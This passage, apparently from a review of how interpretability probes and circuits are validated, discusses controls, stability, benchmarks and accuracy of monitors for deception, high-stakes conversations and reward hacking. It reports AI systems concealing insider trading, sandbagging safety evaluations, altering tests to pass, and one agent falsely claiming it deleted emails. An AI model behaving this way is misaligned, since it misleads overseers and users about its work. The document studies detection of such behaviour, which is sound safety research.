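A good probe is selective, meaning that it is accurate on the real task but close to chance on the control. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than small neural networks that identified parts of speech about as accurately.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports an almost ideal gap between real and control probes. Its probes tracked parity (whether a count is odd or even) and other things in the activations of small models, with accuracies of at least 0.9997. Control probes trained on shuffled labels had average accuracies between 0.498 and 0.502, where guessing would give 0.5.

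A control has to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning would succeed when researchers patched it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how far along the reasoning was. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Shuffling across all positions would also have broken the link between labels and position, so beating that control would not have ruled out the shortcut.

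Low selectivity is a reason to look more closely at a probe, but not a sufficient reason to discard it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a kind of probe that uses a prompt to get the answer out of the language model. The probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although a different test had suggested the opposite. Much of its accuracy on random tags may come from the activations, since they identify the word and a random tag depends on nothing else. This would contradict Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could learn the random tags.

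### Repeating the analysis

SAE training starts from random numbers, so researchers test whether the starting point matters by training two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and counting the features that appear in both. If SAEs found the features that a model really uses, nearly all should recur. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features recurred in an SAE with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B. An engineer who reports that a model has a feature for deception should therefore check whether an SAE trained with a different seed has one too.

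ReLU, an older SAE design, was more repeatable than the newer TopK design. Repeatability alone is not enough reason to choose a design, because a method can give the same wrong result every time. When Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves, TopK recovered more of those features than three other designs, which reconstructed the activations well but missed most of the features. They did not include ReLU in that comparison.

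The usual repeatability test for circuits is to change the data and search again. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) built 100 new datasets for each task by drawing prompts at random from the original set, so some were repeated and others left out. They searched for a circuit in each dataset. For every pair of circuits, they measured overlap as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, so identical circuits score 1.

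The average overlap was 0.561. At that level, two circuits with 20 connections each would share about 14. The researchers tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Rewording the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.799.

Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the importance of a typical connection varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average value, even when calculated exactly. With a popular fast approximation, the variation was often larger than the average. Small differences in these noisy scores can then change which connections the search keeps.

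Some of these circuits matched the full model poorly. For one task on a version of Llama, they had between 3 and 12 connections and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since the searches failed, we would expect them to have found different circuits. A more troubling example is a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Two settings of the same method gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections that had only three in common. Yet each circuit disagreed with the full model on only about a fifth of the prompts, so a researcher judging by performance would have no reason to prefer either.

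### When several explanations fit

More data would reduce the noise but might not show which circuit is right. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examines whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable. The researchers used networks small enough to list and test every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

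One study of a small network found many circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and several consistent accounts of what the neurons in a given circuit were doing. The study also started from possible algorithms and looked for them in the network. More than one got a perfect score on the standard causal test, and each matched several parts of the network. The tests therefore could not single out one explanation, even with complete access and no noise. Larger models may be different, but nobody can list every candidate explanation in a large model to check.

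Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models a copying task in which the model should produce D after a sequence such as A B C D … A B C. They used common words in some prompts and rare words in others, and extracted 75 circuits. The circuits for rare words were larger and had different connections, so a researcher who compared only the circuit diagrams might have concluded that the models copy rare words by a different mechanism.

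However, connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests could have detected a real difference. They trained six small models to follow two rules and confirmed that the rules relied on different components. The same analysis then distinguished the two rules. Few interpretability studies include a positive control like this.

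They also found that the way researchers score a circuit can hide the problem. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those the search had rejected. Keeping them all raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections.

Whether a circuit repeats also depends on the size of its components. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of large components were similar across examples of the same task, but also across different tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied from example to example. A circuit made of large components would therefore pass a repeatability test while revealing little about the task.

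How much this matters depends on the task. An engineer who wants a smaller model with the same behaviour can use any circuit that reproduces that behaviour. But removing a behaviour requires finding every route by which the model can produce it, and even a faithful circuit may be only one of them.

### Comparing methods on genomic models

Researchers can also apply several methods to the same prediction. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) did this with models that read DNA in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. Biologists use such models to predict where transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, will attach to the genome. Each transcription factor tends to attach to a short pattern of DNA letters called a motif. Experiments have located the motif in many stretches of DNA, so researchers can check whether an explanation points to the right place.

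A language model extracted details from 3,575 papers that applied interpretability methods in genomics, and a manual check of 100 papers matched its output 98% of the time. Of the 3,575 papers, 86% used only one method. Nearly half relied on looking at the results to judge whether they made sense, and 2.81% included laboratory experiments to test them. Most reported one to three successes without disclosing how many other cases the researchers had examined.

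For the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues trained three models on five proteins and applied five methods, each of which scores every position in a DNA sequence by its importance. More than 88,000 sequences had known motifs. The proteins posed different difficulties:

| Protein | Why they chose it | Typical overlap between explanation and motif (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| CTCF | Long, distinctive motif, so any valid method should succeed | Above 0.5 |
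| MAX | Chosen as an easy case for the same reason | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| GATA1 | Motif only about six letters long | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | Binds in regions rich in the letters G and C | Near 0 |
| TBP | Binds in regions rich in A and T | Near 0 |

These overlaps are for one of the three models. A paper that showed only a few CTCF sequences would have given a very favourable impression, and the researchers could have found a few good-looking examples even for SP1 and TBP. The MAX result is perhaps the most worrying, because the researchers had included MAX as a case that every valid method must pass.

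The methods also ranked positions differently. Across all positions, the highest rank correlation between any two methods was 0.373, and one pair's was about zero. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because much of a DNA sequence is irrelevant to the prediction and the order of unimportant positions doesn't matter. Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared each method's 20 highest-scoring positions. The closest pair of methods shared about 13 of them.

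An explanation that misses the motif may still be right about the model, which might predict SP1 binding just by counting Gs and Cs. Zhou and colleagues tested this by masking positions, starting with those each method ranked most important. If an explanation is faithful, the model's confidence should drop quickly. For SP1 and TBP it hardly dropped with any of the methods, so the model did not depend on the highlighted positions. It may have relied on a little evidence from across the sequence, in which case no short list of positions could have explained the prediction.

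Zhou and colleagues call for a validation framework modelled on clinical trials, with careful design and full reporting of failures. They divide it into three levels of effort:

- **Low.** Apply at least three methods of different kinds, compare them with random scores, choose the measure of success before looking, and report results for the whole test set. If the methods strongly disagree or do no better than random, stop.
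- **Moderate.** Mask the highlighted positions and compare the effect with masking random ones. Repeat this for different kinds of sequence and levels of confidence.
- **High.** Run laboratory experiments on a random sample from the full range of scores, register the targets beforehand and publish every result.

They also reply to several objections. Some methods come with mathematical guarantees, but these cover properties such as whether the scores add up to the change in the prediction, and methods with good guarantees still contradict one another. High accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned real biology, since the model may use a shortcut. Laboratory experiments provide the strongest evidence but are expensive, and biologists who test only the most promising predictions never learn how often the others are wrong.

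In medical terms, most of this programme is work a laboratory would do before any trial. The comparison with known motifs is closer to clinical validity, but none of the steps measures whether the explanations help biologists choose better experiments. Still, registering a plan and reporting failures would improve studies at every stage.

### Intervening on the model

Causal checks should give stronger evidence than observation alone, because researchers change the model's computation. *Ablation* removes a component by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and if the behaviour disappears, the component seems to be necessary. *Patching* can restore one component's original output in an altered run, and if the behaviour returns, the component seems to be sufficient.

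*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods by their success under such interventions. It has two tracks and four tasks: working out who received an object in a story, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The circuit track tests how well a method finds the important parts of a model. Mueller and colleagues keep a circuit *C* intact, replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt, and calculate:

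faithfulness = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅))

Here *m* measures how strongly the model favours one answer over another, *N* is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit favours the answer as strongly as the full model does. The final measure is the average distance of these scores from 1 across circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards.

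Random circuits were 0.68 to 0.75 away. The best method overall, a fast approximation to patching, was between 0.00 and 0.22 away, depending on the task and model, so methods for finding circuits do detect something real. Exact patching sometimes did much worse than the approximation. Mueller and colleagues had used fewer examples for it because it is slow, but they suggest a more basic reason is that patching tests one connection at a time, and the effect of removing several together can differ from the sum of their separate effects.

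In the second track, methods must locate a particular step in the model's reasoning. For example, people carry a one to add 17 and 25, but not to add 30 and 47. Researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but set the features that supposedly hold the carried digit to their values from 30 + 47. If these are the right features and the model also carries, it should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect.

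A supervised method, which learns its features from labelled examples of the step, did best overall. SAE features were no better than the model's raw neurons. For the step that holds the answer to a science question in Gemma 2, the supervised method averaged 88%, selected neurons 82% and selected SAE features 70%. Scores for the carried digit in Gemma's addition were only about 30%. The methods might have failed to find the digit, or Gemma might add without using a carried digit.

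Even a high score can mislead. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently flexible mapping can align any algorithm perfectly with any network. In experiments, the researchers got nearly perfect scores even on networks with random weights, because the mapping was complex enough to do the computation they were looking for in the network.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on MIB, attributes substantial improvements in the second track to methods with non-linear components. These methods may have found steps in the model's computation that linear methods had missed, or the improvements may have come from the flexibility of the non-linear components. Running the methods on a randomised copy of the model would help distinguish these explanations.

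Negative results are also ambiguous. When researchers remove a component that normally matters, other components can sometimes compensate, making it appear unnecessary. Removing one direction from the activations may also leave the same information elsewhere, which is why *Refit the Probe* argues in its subtitle that removing a direction is not a test of necessity. A sensible precaution is to train a new probe after the removal and see whether it can still find the information. Patching can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, so the edit succeeds even though the explanation of the model's usual behaviour is wrong.

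### What passing these tests supports

Suppose a probe for harmful intent has high selectivity, fails on randomised copies of the model, as it should, and gives nearly the same scores after retraining on new samples. These results support the claim that the probe consistently detects something the model learned that correlates with the labels. That something may not be harmful intent, since a probe for rude words could pass the same tests. Similarly, a stable and faithful circuit supports the claim that a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour on certain prompts, but other sets may also be enough.

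Some researchers would reply that a method can be useful without being faithful in every detail. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* discusses a similar position, that an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model.

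This is a good argument for tolerating imperfect methods, but it doesn't remove the need for controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic outlook, and points out that a benchmark of usefulness can also produce false positives if it has no random comparison. If a probe on a random network detected harmful requests well, it would be a usable filter, though a simple text filter could do the same job. But such a probe wouldn't help someone learn what the text doesn't reveal, such as whether the model has information that contradicts its own answer. A random network has no such information, so a probe that appears to find it there is measuring something else.

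## Accuracy studies: does the reading match the property it is meant to detect?

A probe for harmful intent can pass every control in the previous section and still respond mainly to rude words. To check for this, researchers run the probe on new cases with known answers and count its mistakes. In medicine, this would be a study of clinical validity. The result depends on who decided the right answers and on how closely the new cases resemble the probe's training data. Even a good result can mislead if the property is much rarer in use than in the study.

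### Measures of accuracy, and the problem of rare events

A probe gives each conversation a score, and its users choose a threshold above which the score sets off an alarm. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of bad conversations that set off an alarm, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that do not. The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold catches more bad conversations but produces more false alarms.

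The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad conversation scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Someone who receives an alarm wants to know whether it is real. The share of alarms that are real is the positive predictive value (PPV):

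PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of all conversations that are bad.

Suppose a company monitors ten million conversations, of which one in 100,000 is bad. A probe with 95% sensitivity catches 95 of the 100 bad ones. If its specificity is 99.9%, it also raises about 10,000 false alarms, one for every thousand of the other conversations. Only about 0.94% of its alarms are real (95 / 10,095). On a test set in which half the conversations were bad, 99.9% of the same probe's alarms would be real.

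Perfect sensitivity would add only five true alarms. For half of the alarms to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate about a hundredfold, to one in 105,000. To confirm that rate, it would need about 315,000 harmless conversations without a single alarm, because a probe that raises no alarms on *n* harmless conversations could still plausibly have a false-alarm rate as high as 3/*n*.

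Whether a PPV of 1% is acceptable depends on how the alarms are used. If a company closed accounts automatically, it would punish about 105 innocent customers for every guilty one. If it sent the alarms to human reviewers instead, they would have ten thousand conversations to read rather than ten million. Applying a second check with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity to those alarms would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones, provided that the two checks' errors are independent.

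### Probes for strategic deception

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe to detect strategic deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief in order to achieve something. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method. Goldowsky-Dill's team fed a model a simple factual statement as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. The team left out the last five tokens (words or parts of words), so the probe was trained on "The blue whale is the" but not on the words that show whether the statement is true.

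These labels are certain because the researchers wrote the instructions. But they show only what the researchers told the model to do, and the model has not deceived anybody. The probe is only useful if it also works when a model misleads people without being told to. The original tests included a model concealing insider trading and a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Although the probe was trained on facts about whales, its AUC was above 0.96 on such datasets.

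Natarajan and colleagues then applied the recipe to Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model than the one in the original study, and tested it on ten deception datasets. The average AUC was 0.689. It was 0.984 on a game in which the model is explicitly told to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, it was 0.374, which means that honest replies tended to get higher deception scores than dishonest ones.

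The change of model may explain some of the drop, but nobody would have predicted it from the original figures alone. A developer who uses the same method on a new model should therefore measure the method's accuracy again.

Probes did far better when their training data matched the test. When Natarajan and colleagues trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups. But a probe trained this way can also use any other difference between the groups in that dataset, such as the wording of the prompts. If nobody has collected examples of the kind of deception an auditor is looking for, the auditor has more reason to expect the lower figures.

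To see what made the difference, the researchers trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of token. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC, while the layer and the facts each explained less than 3%. The best single probe raised the average AUC to 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that figure is an upper limit because the researchers chose the probes after seeing the scores. They advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception worry them and choose probes to match, which amounts to stating a context of use.

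### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm, a property that a reader can judge from the text. A request for medical advice would count, but an argument about where to have dinner would not.

GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote about 8,000 training examples in four languages. It then rated each example's stakes from 1 to 10, along with its own confidence. The researchers discarded examples with ratings from 4 to 7 or low confidence. A classifier that only counted words was right on 88.9% of the training data. The researchers also removed examples dominated by telltale words such as "minor".

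One study trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on six outside datasets, including doctors' notes, social media posts about mental health, and requests designed to provoke harmful replies. GPT-4o labelled both the training examples and the test texts. The test texts differed a good deal from the training examples. For instance, the training examples averaged about 100 tokens, while the doctors' notes averaged 785 and the requests 23.

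The AUC was above 0.99 on new synthetic examples and averaged 0.916 on the outside datasets. With the threshold set to allow 1% false alarms, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations. The test sets were half high-stakes and half low-stakes, so almost all of its alarms were correct. The table shows how the share of correct alarms would change with the base rate if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, and compares this probe with the imaginary one from the earlier example.

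| Share of conversations that are bad | Real alarms, high-stakes probe (43% sensitivity, 99% specificity) | Real alarms, imaginary probe (95% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 30% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 49% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.04% | 0.9% |

High-stakes conversations are probably common enough for the upper rows to apply, at least in a service that gives medical or financial advice. McKenzie and colleagues propose the probe as a first filter and suggest that a false-alarm rate of 20 to 40% could be tolerable in that role, because an alarm only triggers a check that takes more resources.

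The researchers tested GPT-4o's labels by rating 20 examples from each outside dataset themselves, with two people on each example. They agreed with GPT-4o on whether the stakes were high or low 87% of the time, and with each other 78% of the time. On the provocative requests, many of which depended on cultural knowledge, they agreed with GPT-4o 75% of the time and with each other 58% of the time. GPT-4o was therefore a reasonable judge of a vague concept. But GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe could have learned its mistakes and scored well for repeating them.

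Handwritten examples showed that the probe sometimes relied on superficial cues. It wrongly flagged a message from someone who had gone through the emergency exit to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted the word "emergency". It also failed to flag praise for "responsible money laundering". As few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used considerably improved its accuracy. A developer with access to real conversations can therefore recover some of the lost accuracy, but needs to set aside other conversations for testing.

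### Reward hacking and false reports by agents

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way the task's designers did not intend. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers can often check whether this happened, so labels for reward hacking should be more reliable than labels for deception, though in practice the quality of reward hacking labels varies.

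Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, labeled text by its source. They trained one copy of each of three small chat models on examples of reward hacking and another copy on ordinary instructions. They then trained a classifier on SAE features of the activations to tell which copy was writing. They tested it on copies trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data, using GPT-4o to judge which answers were actually reward hacking.

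They report the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and PPV. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on the mixed copies and from 0.78 to 0.96 on the copies trained only on hacking, so unfamiliar copies did not cause a consistent drop. The unfamiliar copies differed only modestly, though, because all the copies came from the same base models and the same two sources of data. The classifier may also have learned the general style of a hacking copy, which would appear in that copy's innocent answers too. F1 does not count the harmless cases that a monitor correctly passes, so a company could not use these scores to work out how many false alarms to expect.

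Long agent transcripts are harder to label. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 transcripts of a model working on coding tasks with deliberately faulty tests, which it could pass only by cheating. The model passed this way in 42 of them. An AI judge labelled each sentence or so as hacking or not, and scored an F1 of 0.784 against human labels. Some passages labelled as hacking only discussed a hack, which the model sometimes went on to reject, so the researchers had to filter the labels again for one of their experiments. Under the original labels, a probe that correctly ignored such a passage would have been marked wrong.

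No judge is needed when the environment can detect cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes probes for coding and medical chat whose labels come from an automatic verifier. The researchers kept a fifth of the data for testing but chose the layer with the highest AUC on that same fifth, so the reported figure is somewhat optimistic. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) proposes a general way to get such labels by building loopholes into an environment so that a program can tell with certainty whether an agent used them.

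Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, studied a related problem, agents that misreport their work. They gave agents everyday tasks in simulated applications such as email and shopping, and added pressures such as a corrupted file or a limit on queries. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota before deleting any emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. An AI judge compared each report with the record of what the agent had seen and done, and voted three times on each run. Honest reports of failure did not count as deception.

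The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini models, 37 with false claims and 295 without. At a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless turns, it caught only 7 of the 37. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught them all. A company could not have told from the AUC that, if it could tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate, it would miss about four out of five runs with false claims.

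The 1% false-alarm rate is per turn, so the rate per run can be higher. If an honest run has 16 turns, the average in this benchmark, between 1% and 16% of honest runs would set off an alarm, depending on how the false alarms cluster. The sensitivity estimates are also rough, since they are based on 37 cases.

Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations rather than those of the agents that made the false claims. This works even for agents whose internals are secret. But the probe can detect only what the second model extracts from the transcript, so its accuracy is not evidence that the agent's own activations reveal an intention to deceive.

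### When nobody knows the right answer

An accuracy study needs a reference standard, the method used to decide which cases are truly positive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers currently have no adequate reference standard for strategic deception.

Behaviour can mislead without any intention behind it. A dog that whines at the door and then plays in the garden may want its owner to believe that it needs the toilet, or may have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be responding to the name without intending to deceive. To tell the difference, researchers have to vary what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Few deception datasets include such tests.

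Role-play is another reason to doubt that these tests measure deception. In one MASK prompt, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the President asks after a security incident whether everything is safe. MASK counts false reassurance as dishonest. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the reassurance, but wrote it like a scene from a novel, including a description of its posture. When Smith and colleagues asked it who was likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the model thinks it is writing fiction for a researcher, it may not be trying to deceive anyone, though Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a scene is realistic until someone asks. The insider-trading test that the original deception probe passed also uses role-play.

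A prompt may also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was different. They conclude that the first instruction may have changed the model's belief about itself. If it did, a dataset that labelled "I am Qwen" as a lie would penalise a detector for correctly classifying the statement as honest.

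They also consider several workarounds. Researchers could label a reply as deceptive when the model states its intention to deceive in its written reasoning. This works fairly well for current models, but it treats any unstated deception as honesty, so a probe could get a perfect score by recognising written statements about deceiving people. Researchers could instead train a known false belief into a model, but they would have to check that the model held the belief, which brings back the original problem.

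*A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (Angelou and Smith, 2025) argues that deception may have no simple signal in a model's activations, in which case no amount of labelled data would reveal one. Some models have a direction in their activations that reliably triggers a refusal, and many researchers hope to find something similar for deception. But deception could instead be like a chess program's judgment that one move is better than another, which can result from the whole search without being stored in any one place.

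A reader replied that this risked rejecting useful but imperfect methods, since interpretability tools have sometimes detected models saying things they did not believe. The authors agreed that simple signals may exist for some mental states, but warned against assuming that all mental states have them. One author also accepted that a probe trained to detect one specific bad behaviour may not need a general theory, although its developers must still define the behaviour.

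The studies of agents take that approach. Zhang and colleagues define deception as a report that materially misleads the user, whatever the agent intended, and a verifier checks only whether the agent used a loophole. These labels are much easier to defend, but they are available mainly where a record or verifier could catch the behaviour without a probe. A more informative study would train a probe in some verifiable environments and test it in very different ones, because users will want the probe for settings that have no verifier.

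An imperfect reference standard is especially misleading when bad cases are rare. Suppose an AI judge labels ten million ordinary conversations, again with 100 bad ones, and wrongly marks one in a thousand of the harmless ones as bad. About 10,000 of its "bad" labels would be wrong and at most 100 right. A perfect probe would appear to miss 99% of bad conversations, while a probe that shared the judge's mistakes would look excellent. Someone would need to check the positive labels by hand before using them to measure sensitivity.

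### Very sick patients and very healthy ones

The PSA test looked more accurate on men who already had a diagnosis than on men whose cancer would appear years later. Medical researchers call this kind of distortion spectrum bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it can affect both groups in a study that recruits patients and healthy people separately. The patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity, and the healthy people tend to be the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity.

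A review of 184 accuracy studies by Lijmer and colleagues found that this design overstated performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone from one population. The effect is smaller than it sounds because the review measured performance as an odds ratio. For example, a threefold overstatement would make a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity appear to have about 87% of each, which is still enough to make a mediocre test look promising.

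McKenzie and colleagues created a similar contrast when they discarded the conversations with middling ratings. This was sensible because many of those conversations had no clear right answer, but a deployed monitor has to score them anyway, so its accuracy in use will probably be lower than 0.916 suggests. The training data for deception probes has an even sharper contrast, between a model told to be honest and the same model told to be deceptive. *AgentDecept* is closer to good medical practice because its honest and dishonest runs come from the same tasks, and the honest ones include failures that an agent might have hidden.

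Separate recruitment is sometimes unavoidable. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, had to use it in a study of hearing tests for children starting school because so few children had a hearing problem. They point out that such a study cannot measure predictive values directly, since the researchers chose the proportion of people with the condition.

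AI developers face the same difficulty with rare misbehaviour, but they have plenty of ordinary conversations. They can measure sensitivity on known bad cases, including subtle ones, and the false-alarm rate on a large random sample of real traffic. If bad conversations are very rare, nearly every alarm in that sample will be false, so the sample needs little labelling. Developers can then estimate the PPV for a range of plausible base rates, as in the table above.

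### From an accurate reading to a better decision

An accuracy study done this way can show how often high scores go with a certain label for a particular model and kind of conversation, but not whether anyone who sees the scores will make better decisions. *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, a review of cancer tests, says that researchers often confuse the two.

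Even an accurate probe may not help. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, reviewers may start to dismiss alarms without reading them properly. They may also spend hours confirming cases that customers had already reported. In *AgentDecept*, an AI judge with access to the execution records had identified the false reports before anyone trained a probe on them. The probe's AUC of 0.979 does not show what a company with similar records would want to know, which is whether the probe catches false reports that the judge misses, or catches the same ones sooner or more cheaply.

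## Comparisons with simpler methods

An accurate probe may still add nothing to a company's existing text classifier. Comparison with a simpler method is therefore the first test of usefulness. An interpretability method that gives no better results than a simpler one is unlikely to improve decisions.

### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, both methods get the same data, tuning effort and computing budget, and the baseline is the best known simple method. Researchers can break these conditions without noticing. Suppose they try ten versions of a new method, each with a true AUC of 0.90, and chance shifts each measured score by about 0.01. The best of the ten will score about 0.915 on average. If they tried only one version of an equally good baseline, they would probably report an improvement that doesn't exist.

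Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, guarded against this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". They started with five standard ways to train a probe on raw activations, from logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe) to small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then added probes trained on SAE features and repeated the process. The change in test AUC estimates what a practitioner gains from having SAEs.

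Compute is harder to equalise, because methods use it at different times. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE for GPT-4o on 136 billion tokens before fitting any probes to it. Asking GPT-4o whether a passage contains violence needs no training, but it takes an extra run of the model for every passage. A company that monitors millions of conversations may not be able to afford those runs, but one that checks only a hundred has no reason to train an SAE.

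### Harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on SAEs, tested whether SAEs helped to recognise harmful requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They chose this practical task because they expected SAEs to have an advantage on it. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental patterns in its training data. The team expected that a probe limited to a few SAE features would rely on meaningful concepts, such as violence, and therefore cope better with new disguises.

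The training data combined harmful requests from one public dataset with harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful requests had jailbreaks added, using four kinds of jailbreak in total. Some harmful-looking requests were made innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The test of unfamiliar cases used two other jailbreaks, different source datasets and different innocent changes, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 unfamiliar ones.

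On Gemma 2 9B, the linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar cases. A probe using a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, SAE probes fit the training data well but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar cases. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

The team also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. Their AUC was about 0.002 lower than that of probes on the original activations on familiar test cases, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had evidently discarded information that mattered mainly when the disguises changed.

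The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the original datasets. One of the features that best separated the two datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and the team realised that only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the final comparison. Without that correction, the linear probe might have learned to rely on the same differences and done worse.

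The baseline also scored 0.999, so SAEs could hardly have beaten it, although they could have come closer. Smith and colleagues did not consider this result enough to change their plans by itself, but together with negative results from other groups, it led them to give basic SAE research a lower priority while keeping SAEs as one tool among several. Both methods in this comparison read activations, so it doesn't show whether a classifier that reads only the text would have done as well.

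### Apparent wins that vanished

Kantamneni and colleagues examined the same question on 113 datasets, with tasks that included recognising front-page headlines and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the datasets, but adding SAE probes to the set of methods to choose from slightly lowered the average test AUC.

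The researchers had expected SAEs to be more useful under difficult conditions. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, and flipped up to half of the labels. They also tested probes on changed data, such as text translated into another language. On average, SAEs gave no advantage under any of these conditions. In one translation test, a feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea of a living room.

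In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say they were repeatedly misled by promising results. SAE probes seemed to perform best on some datasets with many wrong labels, but only when the researchers picked the best method by its test score. When they chose by validation score, as a practitioner would have to, they could not reliably tell which method was better.

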